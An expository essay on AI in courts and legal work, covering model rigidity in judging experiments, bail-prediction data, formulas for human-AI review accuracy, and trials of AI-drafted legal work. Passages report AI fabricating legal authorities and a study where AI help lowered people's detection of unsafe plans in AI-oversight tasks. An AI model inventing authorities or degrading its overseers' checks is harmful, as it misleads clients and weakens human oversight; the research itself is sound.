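A rule bases the outcome on facts anyone can check, such as where an accident happened. A standard names the relevant considerations and leaves the decision-maker to weigh them. Wyoming uses a rule and South Dakota uses a standard. The judges gave the expected answer more often under the rule (77%) than under the standard (46%), though the difference could be due to chance.

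Under a standard, a judge who gave a different answer was not obviously wrong. South Dakota's test lists the place of the injury, the place of the conduct that caused it, the parties' homes and the centre of their relationship. Klerman and Spamann relied on two decisions in which the state's supreme court had applied the law of the parties' shared home state. Posner and Saran reply that the test permits other results, so some of the judges may have weighed the factors differently. One judge, for instance, chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all happened there.

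The judges' written reasons help separate discretion from error. Under the standard, 26 rulings departed from the expected answer. In 14 of them, the judge treated the two people as living in different states because the driver had moved after the accident. This was an error, since the test depends on where they lived when the accident happened. The other 12 rulings could be legitimate uses of discretion. Counting all 12 as correct would raise the judges' score under the standard from 46% to 71%. GPT-5 would still have a perfect score, because nobody disputes that the standard allows the answer it gave.

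These results give some evidence of how often judges depart from the expected answer for good reasons. In this experiment, more than half of the departures under the standard involved a plain mistake. But the judges had no clerks and less than an hour, so that share may be lower in real courts.

Lawyers have argued for about a century over whether judges should depart from the law. Formalists hold that a judge should apply the legal rules whatever the result. Legal realists reply that judges also respond to fairness and policy, and many realists think this is good because it prevents absurd outcomes. If those realists are right, a model that always follows the rules lacks something that a good judge has.

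Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested this difference more widely. They compared about 50,000 decisions by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments based on short invented cases. People balanced the legal rule against the justice of the particular case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to do justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents had little effect on the models. They became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy for a litigant or to predict what a judge would decide, but remained far more rigid than people.

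An office that uses such a model therefore makes a legal choice when it writes the instructions. If it tells the model to apply the rule, the model will probably do so even in a case where most people would hesitate. All three models are fairly old, and newer ones may balance the two better. But GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were stricter on the choice-of-law problem than most of the older models, so being more capable in general did not make them more flexible.

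Katz and Zamir also found much less variation among the models' answers than among people's. Consistency is usually a merit, since two debtors with identical files should get the same result, but it is a disadvantage when the shared answer is wrong. If one judge in ten misreads a requirement, the mistake affects a tenth of the parties, and other judges' rulings may expose it. If a court uses only one model, the same mistake affects every party, and there are no conflicting rulings to reveal it.

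In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o was probably a worse judge than the professionals, because it decided like the students and most people do not think students would make better judges. Posner repeated the point in an April 2026 lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* The argument is weak because students may be worse than judges at running a trial or assessing a witness but better at applying a precedent to agreed facts, which was the only task in the experiment.

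Posner's other point in the lecture is stronger. In a case that could go either way, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." This argument is about authority and does not depend on who is more accurate. Posner and Saran suggest that AI might decide low-stakes disputes where rules apply mechanically, subject to review by human judges. Strict rule-following is clearly a merit there. A clerk who counts four years from the last payment on a debt makes an error if sympathy changes the count. When the law gives a standard instead of a rule, a single accuracy score is much less informative, and the office has to measure something else.

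### Grading answers when there is no agreed truth

Researchers can sometimes test people and AI by hiding a known answer from them. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) took three contract disputes, concealed a term of each contract, asked people and six AI models to predict what it provided, and compared their predictions with the parties' original wording. Laypeople did about twice as well as chance, law students did slightly better, and lawyers were right nearly 60% of the time. An office that assumes its experts are always right can therefore be badly mistaken. A law firm could run the same test with old contracts, though predicting what the parties wrote is a narrower task than deciding what a court should enforce.

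Another method is to ask experts which of two answers they prefer. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, recruited 16 professors who taught contract law from the same casebook. The researchers chose 40 questions of the kind students ask after class, such as what a case held or how the law would apply to new facts. Each professor answered ten questions that they had not written. Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool with access to the casebook, each answered all 40. The professors then made 2,918 choices between pairs of unlabelled answers, picking the one they would rather give a student. They never judged their own answers.

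The professors preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time. The models' lead was almost as large on hypothetical cases, which call for judgment, as on questions of recall. The professors flagged 3.5% of AI answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12.1% of their colleagues'. Longer answers tended to win, but the researchers had kept the AI's answers about as long as the professors', and differences in length and style explained only part of the preference. Professors who saw the same pair of answers agreed more often than a general preference for AI answers would explain, which suggests they shared a standard.

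However, the professors were told to spend no more than about three minutes writing each answer and to do no research. Those conditions are reasonably close to a conversation after class, but not to paid legal advice. The professors' results also varied widely. The strongest won 51% of comparisons with the models and the weakest won 3%, while the share of each professor's answers flagged as harmful ranged from 1% to almost 40%. An office should therefore measure the people who would do the work. A model that beats the average member of staff may be no better than the specialist who now handles the difficult files, in which case replacing that specialist would not improve quality.

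Preference tests also depend on how persuasive the text is. *Generative Misinterpretation*, by Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, argues that LLMs can produce convincing legal prose without the reasoning that gives a judge's ruling its authority. This matters less for a tutor, because a student mostly needs a clear and correct explanation. A litigant is also entitled to a decision that someone reached by considering the evidence. Blind grading cannot show whether that happened, however many professors take part.

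Grimmelman and colleagues also object that small changes to a model's settings or instructions can reverse its answer to a legal question. But in the choice-of-law case, GPT-5 again followed the law every time when Posner and Saran rewrote its instructions to explain that it was taking part in an experiment and which facts they had varied. That test covers only one alternative wording of one case, so it does not fully answer the objection. An office can easily check for the problem by rewording its own instructions in several reasonable ways and counting how many answers change. If many do, the accuracy score reflects the particular wording as much as the model.

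### What court records leave out

Experiments use invented cases or a small number of real ones. Court records cover many more decisions, made by real judges under normal pressure, but a court's own decisions determine which outcomes appear in its records.

Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants, releases 60 and jails 40. Six of the 60 later miss a court date. An AI system would also release 60 people, including 45 whom the judge released. Three of those 45 missed court. The other 15 were in jail, so nobody knows whether they would have missed court. If one of them would have, the AI's total is four and it beats the judge. If the judge jailed them for a reason the file did not record, and six would have missed court, the AI's total is nine and the judge was better. The records are identical in both situations, which researchers call the problem of selective labels. It also affects tax offices,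 which learn about errors only in the returns they audit.

The records can also mislead because judges have several aims. Suppose ten of the 40 people in jail would have come to court, but the judge jailed them because they had threatened a witness. In a comparison that counts only missed court dates, these ten detentions would look pointless, and an AI that released all ten would look better than the judge. This problem is usually called omitted payoffs, because the comparison leaves out something the judge was trying to achieve.

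In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) dealt with much of the selective labels problem in a study of bail decisions in New York City. They trained a model to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, it combined many decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it. Some judges released more people than others, and the court assigned cases in a way that gave strict and lenient judges similar defendants. The researchers could therefore start with the people whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes they knew, and use the model to choose which of them to jail.

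For example, a lenient judge might release 90 of 100 defendants, 12 of whom miss court, while a strict judge with similar defendants releases 80, 10 of whom miss court. The model then picks 10 of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. If five of those 10 missed court, only seven of the remaining 80 did. The model has released as many people as the strict judge with three fewer missed dates, and the researchers have not had to guess anyone's behaviour.

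The method can only test a model that jails more people than the lenient judge did. To estimate the effect of releasing people whom judges had jailed, Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume that those people would behave like released defendants with similar records. They then checked how much the results changed if the jailed defendants were riskier than they looked. Their simulation ranked all defendants by predicted risk and released those with the lowest risk first. This would reduce crime, defined here as failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduce the number in jail by up to 41.9% with the same amount of crime.

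Some of the evidence does not depend on assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Judges released almost half of the people the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released then missed court. The judges may have seen something reassuring that was not in the records, but on average it did not reliably predict that a defendant would come to court.

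To test for omitted payoffs, Kleinberg and colleagues checked whether the model did better on missed court dates by doing worse on something else judges might care about. They found that the gains extended to every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, and that the model could achieve them while reducing racial disparities in jailing. They could only check aims they could measure in the data, so a judge who released a mother to care for her children would still appear to have misjudged the risk.

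Whether such an aim should count in the judge's favour depends on the law. New York's statute required judges to consider only the risk of flight, but Posner and Saran report that many also considered public safety and the seriousness of the charge. A formalist would call that disobedience and prefer the model, while a realist might say the judges were correcting an overly narrow statute. In a state whose law lists several factors, a model that predicts only missed court dates would cover just part of what judges must consider, so its advantage over them would be less relevant.

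The two headline figures are also upper estimates, from a simulation in which every decision follows the model's ranking. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say the wider evidence is mixed on whether algorithms predict better than judges. A randomised trial of a pretrial score has since compared judges with the score working alone. The New York study is good evidence that judges often ranked defendants badly, but weaker evidence about how much a court would gain in practice.

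### Newer models

The models in these legal experiments are already old, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both came out in 2025. Salinas and colleagues extended their ranking to newer models, with another model, Llama 4 Maverick, as the grader. They first confirmed that it could reproduce the professors' majority view. Claude Opus 4.7 came first, and every AI model ranked above the average professor.

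However, Salinas and colleagues note that AI graders tend to favour longer answers and answers from models in their own family. If an office uses an LLM to compare its staff's answers with that LLM's own, the result could therefore be biased, so people should grade at least a sample without knowing who wrote each answer. The ranking also covers only short answers to students' questions, so it provides little evidence about longer work, such as the legal research questions that Drozdov and colleagues set. The best model got fewer than half of those questions fully right.

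Newer or more specialised systems were not always better. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, as did NotebookLM and a commercial tutoring product, even though both of those products run on Gemini 2.5 Pro and had access to the casebook. A court choosing between two systems can't assume that the later release, or the one with its own documents attached, will do better on the court's cases. It could test both on a few hundred old files.

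## Working out whether a team would beat the better of the two

An office that has scored its staff and its AI separately still doesn't know how well they would do together. If a clerk is right on 85% of files and an AI on 92%, the team might reach 95%, or only 88%. The outcome depends on which of the AI's answers the clerk changes, and the office can estimate that before it commits to an arrangement.

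### When review improves on the AI

Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a file meets a requirement, and a reviewer accepts or reverses the answer. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the reviewer corrects. The false override rate, *o*, is the share of its right answers that the reviewer reverses.

The final answer is right if the AI was right and the reviewer left it alone, or if the AI was wrong and the reviewer caught the mistake. Adding the two gives

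team accuracy = *a* × (1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*) × *c*

The team therefore beats the AI only if (1 − *a*) × *c* is greater than *a* × *o*, meaning the reviewer corrects more answers than they spoil. On a yes-or-no task, every override either corrects an answer or spoils one, so more than half of the overrides must be right.

Suppose a reviewer catches half of the AI's errors (*c* = 0.5) and reverses 3% of its right answers (*o* = 0.03). The table shows what happens to 1,000 files.

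| AI accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 24 | 87.6% |
| 92% | 40 | 28 | 93.2% |
| 99% | 5 | 30 | 96.5% |

The reviewer has the same catch rate (*c*) and false override rate (*o*) in every row. Review adds about one percentage point of accuracy when the AI is right 92% of the time, but it more than triples the errors when the AI is right 99% of the time, because 1,000 cases then contain only ten mistakes to catch and 990 right answers that the reviewer might wrongly reverse. Review stops improving accuracy once the AI's own accuracy reaches *c* ÷ (*c* + *o*), which is about 94.3% here. To improve on the 99% AI, a reviewer who catches half its errors could wrongly reverse no more than about one right answer in 200.

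Synergy also requires the team to beat the person alone. An official who is right on 95% of files unaided would do worse as part of the team that scores 93.2%.

Both *c* and *o* may change when the AI improves. The remaining errors may be harder to spot, and reviewers who rarely see one may stop looking. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people matched faces with an AI's help. After a round in which the AI was always right and they received feedback, participants relied on it more and made more errors when it was wrong. An office therefore has to measure both rates again after a major update. It can also try to raise the catch rate when it sets up the human check.

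### When one kind of error does more harm

The formula counts all errors equally, but a court may consider some worse than others. Approving a defective debt file can leave someone paying money they don't owe, while sending back a sound file may only delay the creditor. To allow for this, the office weights each corrected error and each new error by the harm it would cause.

When the AI is 99% accurate, the reviewer corrects five errors and introduces about 30, so review is worthwhile only if the corrected errors are about six times as harmful as the new ones. When the AI is 92% accurate, review improves accuracy but does more harm than good if the new errors are more than about 1.45 times as harmful as the corrected ones.

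An AI and its reviewer can each wrongly approve or wrongly reject a file, so the office should do the calculation separately for approvals and rejections. Suppose the 99% accurate AI approves 9,000 of 10,000 files, including 50 defective ones, and rejects the other 1,000, including 50 sound ones. The court considers a wrongful approval 20 times as bad as a wrongful rejection.

If the same reviewer checks the approvals, they prevent 25 wrongful approvals and cause about 269 wrongful rejections. Each wrongful approval counts as 20 wrongful rejections, so the check prevents the equivalent of 500 and reduces harm overall. If they check the rejections, they correct 25 wrongful rejections but approve about 29 defective files, which count as 570 wrongful rejections. The court should have the reviewer check only the approvals, and give creditors a way to object to a rejection.

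Some researchers build the same distinction into the AI's advice. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026), for example, sets separate targets for avoiding advice that leads people away from a right answer and for helping them recover from a wrong one. In a crowdsourced task, a stricter recovery target led people to recover the right answer more often.

### The most a team could gain

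To estimate the largest possible gain, an office can have its staff and the AI judge the same files separately, then count the files that only the staff got right and those that only the AI got right. If the office could always pick the correct answer when the two disagreed, its gain over the better side would equal the share of files that only the weaker side got right. If that share is 1%, no method of choosing between their answers can add more than one percentage point of accuracy.

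*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 3,957 questions related to overseeing AI systems, such as whether a planned action is unsafe. The researchers recruited 416 people online and took the most common answer among three raters for each question. The raters were right on 62.5% of questions and Claude on 65.3%. The raters were right and Claude wrong on 12.7%, so a team that always chose the right answer when either side had it would have reached 78.0%.

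The office could also ask whether a second AI would do as well as a human reviewer. In that study, Sonnet's errors overlapped more with those of Google's Gemini than with people's. On the test questions, a perfect referee would have scored 74.9% when choosing between the two models, and 78% to 79% when choosing between either model and the raters. People were therefore more useful than a second model as a second opinion, even though they were slightly less accurate than Sonnet.

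However, the raters caught fewer of Sonnet's errors when they saw three candidate answers from it. They were right on 20.6% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, down from 36.7% when they worked alone. They were also wrong on fewer of the questions that Sonnet got right, about 16% instead of 24%. Putting the new rates into the formula gives an accuracy of 61.7%, which is worse than Sonnet alone and slightly worse than the unaided raters.

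When Gemini instead helped by dividing each task into parts, the catch rate fell by a similar amount, but the share of spoiled answers halved. The raters reached 64.5%, about one percentage point above Gemini alone. But with either kind of help, raters were worse at recognising unsafe detailed plans. Their accuracy on those plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet and 84.9% with Gemini, while it rose on safe plans. An inspectorate would probably decide that the gain on safe plans didn't justify the loss on unsafe ones. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish that the help caused the changes.

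The limit applies only to choosing between two finished answers. People who work through a problem with an AI can sometimes reach an answer neither had alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, and people with AI help improved on questions the AI could not solve by itself.

### What experiments have found

That result is unusual. In their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues collected 106 experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. These gave 370 effect sizes, each comparing a team with the better of its two members. On average the teams did worse, with Hedges' *g* of −0.23 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07.

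Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (how widely scores vary), corrected for small samples. It lets researchers pool experiments that used different scales. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means the team scored 2.3 points below its better member. The teams did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64.

The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI performed better. When the people did, the teams beat both (*g* = 0.46), and when the AI did, the teams did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The teams with a stronger AI may have fallen short partly because people who are less accurate than the AI misjudge when to trust it. By the formula, a stronger AI also makes it harder for the team to do better, because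 the person has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change to wrong ones.

The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so few of them involved LLMs. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the review found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023, but newer evidence suggests that the problem has persisted. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues found a *g* of −0.35 for generative AI, or −0.20 after they removed outlying experiments.

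Results varied greatly between experiments, so both averages are poor predictors of what will happen in one office. The Los Angeles default-judgment trial, for instance, seemed to show slight synergy. An office's own catch and false override rates are much more informative than either average.

The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 2024 review in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*. Participants typically did about 30 tasks in one session without outcome feedback, meaning they weren't told the correct answers after making their decisions. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback.

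Teams with feedback had a *g* of 0.12 and teams without it had −0.17, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with *g* clearly negative without feedback (−0.31) and positive but uncertain with it (0.30). A plausible reason is that explanations help only people who have learned from experience which ones to trust.

This evidence is tentative because none of the experiments randomly varied whether people received feedback, so the studies that provided feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. But it should concern courts, where feedback is scarce. A clerk who wrongly approves a default judgment will usually hear nothing more about it, since the defendant never took part.

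### Why stated confidence is not enough

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that a team is not guaranteed to avoid these losses by following whichever side is surer of its answer. They assume that both sides are calibrated, which is a generous assumption about people. If a calibrated clerk gives each of 100 files an 80% chance of being defective, 80 of them are.

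Under the theorem, any fixed rule that turns the two probabilities into a yes or no will sometimes do worse than the less accurate side, unless the rule essentially always follows the same side. In a small example of how this can happen, a clerk and an AI each estimate the chance that a file is defective, for 40 files.

| Files | Clerk's estimate | AI's estimate | Actually defective |
|---|---|---|---|
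| 20 | 80% | 80% | 20 |
| 10 | 80% | 40% | 4 |
| 10 | 40% | 80% | 4 |

The clerk and the AI are both calibrated. Each gave an estimate of 80% for 30 files, 24 of which were defective, and 40% for ten files, four of which were. If each marks a file as defective whenever the estimate is above 50%, each is right on 30 of the 40 files, or 75%.

If the office follows whichever of the two is more confident, it marks all 40 files as defective, because an estimate of 80% is further from 50% than an estimate of 40% is. It is right on only 28 of them, or 70%. Averaging the two estimates gives the same result, because the average on the disputed files is 60%. Either rule does worse than the clerk or the AI alone.

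The office would do better to mark a file as defective only when both sides thought so. It would then be right on 32 files, or 80%. But it could not know this from the estimates alone. In another office, most of the disputed files might be defective, and the same rule would lose accuracy. To choose a rule, an office needs records of who was right when its staff and the AI disagreed.

The theorem means that calibrated estimates alone are not enough to guarantee success, not that teams usually fail. Peng and colleagues identify two conditions under which other methods work. One is independent errors, as when jurors who are each more likely right than wrong reach their views separately and then vote. The other is learning from records of how the two sides' judgments relate to each other and to the outcomes.

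Another exception is when a calibrated side is completely certain, because it is then right and the other side can safely defer to it. One side can therefore make the decisions while the other corrects only obvious mistakes, as in some sports where a machine makes the line calls. For example, a clerk could leave the AI's marks alone unless the cited page plainly lacked the required date. The clerk would miss subtler errors, but would wrongly change so few correct marks that the check could improve the results of even a very accurate AI.

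### Showing, merging and routing

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes three basic ways to combine a person and an AI. An office can show the AI's answer to the person, merge their separate judgments, or send each case to one or the other.

| Method | What the person does | What produces the final answer | What the office needs to measure |
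|---|---|---|---|
| Showing | Sees the AI's answer on every case and decides | The person | Catch and false override rates with the answer on screen |
| Merging | Judges every case without seeing the AI's answer | A formula | How often each side errs, and whether they err on the same cases |
| Routing | Decides only the cases sent to them | The person or the AI | Which cases each side is more likely to get right |

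Showing the AI's answer to the person who decides is by far the most common arrangement, and it keeps the decision with a person where the law requires that. Its weakness is that the AI's answer influences the person who is supposed to check it. Kokje and colleagues report that in earlier face-matching studies, people with AI help did not do better than the AI alone. In their own first experiment, the AI was about 93% accurate. Of 94 participants, 30 beat that figure without help, and between 30 and 40 beat it when they saw the AI's answers, depending on how accurate they had been told the AI was.

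Whether a team beats the better of the two may depend on the person's skill. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, the average person with help also scored below the algorithm alone, but a relatively skilled subgroup working with the algorithm did better than either the subgroup or the algorithm alone. An office that shows its reviewers the AI's answers might therefore get better results than the AI alone from some reviewers and worse results from others.

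Merging avoids this influence because each side judges before their answers are combined. The best-known example comes from forensic face examiners, who compare photographs and may testify about whether they show the same person. In *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*, Phillips and colleagues (2018) compared examiners and other people with four algorithms developed between 2015 and 2017. The study's 184 human participants, 87 of them trained experts (ID Tech Wire, *Facial Recognition Most Effective When Humans and Machines Put Their Heads Together*), judged 20 very difficult pairs of images (Intagliata, Scientific American).

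The newest algorithm scored above the median examiner. Forensic Magazine's *Who is Better at Face Recognition* reports that when the researchers averaged different participants' ratings of whether the faces matched, combining one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's gave the best results. Combining an examiner's ratings with those of either of two weaker algorithms did about as well as combining two examiners' ratings. Medical Xpress (2018) reported that combining ratings also addresses the wide variation between examiners, which White, one of the researchers, called a problem because usually only one examiner presents the decision in court.

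These results are now mainly of historical interest. The best algorithm was then roughly as accurate as good examiners, so each could add useful information. Averaging an examiner's judgments equally with those of a much stronger algorithm could give less accurate results than using the algorithm alone.

A formula can instead weight each side by its record. Suppose an AI estimates a 70% chance that a file is defective, but the clerk, who hasn't seen the estimate, passes it. In the past, the clerk has passed 20% of defective files and 90% of sound ones. Out of 100 such files, 70 would be defective, and the clerk would pass 14 of them. The other 30 would be sound, and the clerk would pass 27. Of the 41 files the clerk passes, 14 are defective, so the merged estimate of the chance of a defect is 34%.

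This calculation assumes that the clerk and the AI don't tend to make mistakes on the same files. If a blurred scan misleads both, the formula counts the same evidence twice and gives an overconfident result. Nalisnick and colleagues tested the formula on pictures that both people and an AI had classified, and the best-calibrated version of the AI never produced the best combination. When a simulated person saw only patient details and the AI saw only an image, better calibration improved the result. Merging is therefore most promising when the person has information the AI lacks.

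Merging the two judgments by formula also takes a lot of work, because a person must judge every case from scratch. And if the formula's output settles the matter, no person has decided it. Merging is therefore better suited to expert evidence, where an examiner can explain the method to a court, than to a ruling that the law reserves for a judge.

Routing can save far more time because the person sees only some of the cases. In the usual approach, called learning to defer, a system trained on past cases estimates how likely the person and the AI each are to be right about a new case, then sends it to the one with the better chance. Websites already do something similar when a model removes clearly prohibited posts and sends ambiguous ones to a moderator.

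Knowing which cases to send to the clerk is difficult. A clerk may recognise a debt buyer whose papers have been unreliable before, but the routing system can't use that knowledge if it isn't in the file. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that such hidden information generally keeps the system from making the best possible choices. If the system knew enough to predict the clerk's judgment in detail, there might be little reason to involve the clerk.

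Recent tests have found small gains at best. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, routed questions between GPT-5-mini and groups of online participants according to how confident each was. The AI alone was right on 68.9% of questions, the people alone on 49.9%, and the routed combination on 69.3%. The study was too small to tell whether the extra 0.4 points were due to chance. The people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, but the AI's confidence did not reliably identify those questions. The participants were not experts, so a court's specialists might add more.

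Routing had more room to help in Shi and colleagues' study, because the people and AI were almost equally accurate, but it still did not help on average. Across 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and human–AI pairs, even the best-performing routing rule for each averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two alone. The AI's confidence was informative, but not enough for routing to improve on that baseline. Sonnet was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

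More elaborate training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) compared several methods on a task where the experts were other AI models. The best expert was 84.8% accurate, and perfect routing among the experts would have raised that to 94.6%. But every method except the paper's own did worse than a system that never deferred.

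An office could instead divide the work by step, without trying to predict who will be right on each file. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the studies differed in other ways that might explain this. Xu and colleagues tested such a division on questions where the AI was unsure. It raised people's accuracy by 10 points on a factual search task and 25 points on questions about long texts, but did not help them detect deception. In the deception task, the AI had split up the subject of each conversation, such as gardening advice, and left out whether the other AI was behaving suspiciously. A court that divides a file should choose the parts itself and include the legal question it has to answer.

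## When AI drafts and a lawyer checks

The simplest way to divide legal work by step is for an AI to draft and a lawyer to check. Law firms have long worked this way with junior lawyers, with partners correcting and signing their drafts. A junior may misread a case but rarely invents one, so partners could usually assume that the cases in a junior's draft existed, which they can't do with an AI's draft.

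### The procedure

Suppose a client asks whether a contract can stop a departing employee from joining a competitor for a year. The lawyer could handle the memo on this question in five steps.

1. The lawyer sets the question, naming the state whose law applies and the facts that matter, and supplies the sources if they already have them.
2. The AI researches the law or writes a draft.
3. The lawyer checks every authority and every fact against its source.
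4. The lawyer revises the draft and decides whether its conclusion is right.
5. The lawyer signs.

Almost all the time saved comes from having the AI write the draft. Checking the draft uses up some of that time, but the lawyer can't skip it, because professional duties require it and invented passages read just like sound ones. The lawyer has to confirm that each authority exists, contains the quoted words, supports the point, and hasn't been displaced by a later court or statute. The lawyer also has to check that names, dates and amounts match the client's file. Framing the question at the start is just as necessary, since a question about the wrong state's law produces a polished answer that is no use to the client.

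Whether the arrangement saves time depends on how much the lawyer has to check. Suppose the memo would take six hours without AI. With AI, the lawyer spends half an hour on the question and the draft, and an hour on revision. If the draft cites 12 authorities and each takes ten minutes to open and read, checking takes two hours and the whole job takes three and a half. If it cites 30, checking takes five hours and the whole job takes six and a half, longer than it would without AI. Asking the AI for only the few authorities that matter most therefore helps.

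In many contexts, lawyers had taken longer to review and correct AI-assisted work than to produce the work directly, according to *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, an Insurance Thought Leadership article by a co-author of one of the trials below. The article adds that newer evidence was beginning to favour AI.

### Trials of speed and quality

In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) describe the first randomised trial of LLM help with legal analysis. In the summer of 2023, they gave 60 University of Minnesota law students several hours of training in using GPT-4, then set them four tasks typical of a junior lawyer's work. They randomly assigned students to do each task with or without GPT-4, and the graders did not know who had used it.

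| Task | Change in grade with GPT-4 (4.0 scale) | Change in time |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit) | +0.17 | −24.1% |
| Contract | +0.24 | −32.1% |
| Section of an employee handbook | +0.07 | −21.1% |
| Client memo | −0.07 | −11.8% |

The students worked much faster, but the quality of their work barely changed. Even the largest gain in quality, on the contract, was less than the difference between a B and a B+. The client memo, probably the task that needed the most legal analysis, improved least in both speed and quality. Where GPT-4 did improve quality, it helped the weaker students most.

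Before they saw their grades, the students correctly identified the tasks on which GPT-4 had helped most. That is encouraging for a firm that lets its lawyers choose when to use AI. But a reviewer needs to know which clause of a particular contract the AI got wrong, and that is harder than knowing that the AI is good at contracts.

Quality rose more clearly in a later trial with better tools. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested two AI tools against work without AI. Vincent AI, from the legal research company vLex, searches legal materials and bases its answer on what it finds, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early reasoning model, which worked through a problem in steps before answering. Two law firms and two universities paid for the trial, and the tools' makers provided free access.

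The trial involved 127 students from Minnesota and Michigan and six assignments, according to LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025), which covered an early version of the paper. On four of the assignments, o1-preview raised quality by about 10% to 28% and Vincent AI by 8% to 15%. Each tool also cut the time spent on five of the six assignments, by 12% to 28% with o1-preview and 14% to 37% with Vincent AI. Neither tool improved quality on the one transactional task, a non-disclosure agreement.

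The gains were mainly in clarity, organisation and professionalism, though o1-preview also deepened the analysis in three assignments. The evidence that either tool improved accuracy was mixed, except in an assignment based on a single supplied document, where o1-preview did improve it. A supervising partner should worry about these results, because a clearer and better organised memo is more persuasive even if it is wrong.

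The finished assignments also contained 11 fabrications when students used o1-preview, but only three when they used Vincent AI. According to an early abstract of *AI-Powered Lawyering*, the Vincent AI figure was about the same as for students who had no AI. If each student completed all six assignments and used each tool for a third of them, there was roughly one fabrication for every 23 assignments with o1-preview and one for every 85 with Vincent AI. These numbers are small, but they include only the fabrications left after whatever checking the students did. In this trial, retrieval apparently removed the extra risk of fabrication, along with some of the gain in quality.

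An AI can also help a lawyer read a document without drafting anything. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) asked 206 law students to find passages in legal complaints and judge the complaints' quality. Each student saw either a one-sentence AI summary, passages the AI had highlighted, both, or neither. Highlighting cut the time students took by 30% without lowering any measure of quality. The summaries had no effect, and students who had both were slower than those who had only highlighting.

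A plausible reason is that a highlight takes readers to the words they need, while a summary gives them another text to compare with the original. The task also consisted partly of finding passages, which suits highlighting, so the 30% may not carry over to other work. Two of the four researchers worked for Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research tools. Even so, the result suggests that having an AI tool link each statement in its draft to the exact passage that supports it is an easy way to speed up checking.

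### Does early help weaken a lawyer's understanding?

Many lawyers fear that juniors who let an AI do their reading will never learn to reason for themselves. According to Law360's *ABA Flags AI Fears*, the lawyer Claudia Ray asked in an American Bar Association report whether relying on AI would produce new lawyers who are "simply worse at their jobs". In April 2026, Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz published *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, which tests a short-term version of this fear.

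About 100 second- and third-year Minnesota students played associates at a law firm. They worked on servitudes on personal property, which are restrictions that bind later owners of a movable object. The researchers chose this subject because they wanted one the students would not already know. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the four tasks, and its author commented on a draft of the researchers' paper.

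| Task | Time limit | What students could consult | Early-AI group | Late-AI group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the legal rule in a memo | 75 minutes | Five legal sources | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No AI |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions | 10 minutes | Nothing | No AI | No AI |
| Write a memo applying the rule to new facts | 60 minutes | Their own summary | No AI | No AI |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Their own second memo | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

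In an interview for the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz said the researchers told students in the early group to upload the sources and ask Gemini to combine them into a rule. The students then had to read the sources themselves, check Gemini's account against them and ask follow-up questions about anything unclear or incomplete.

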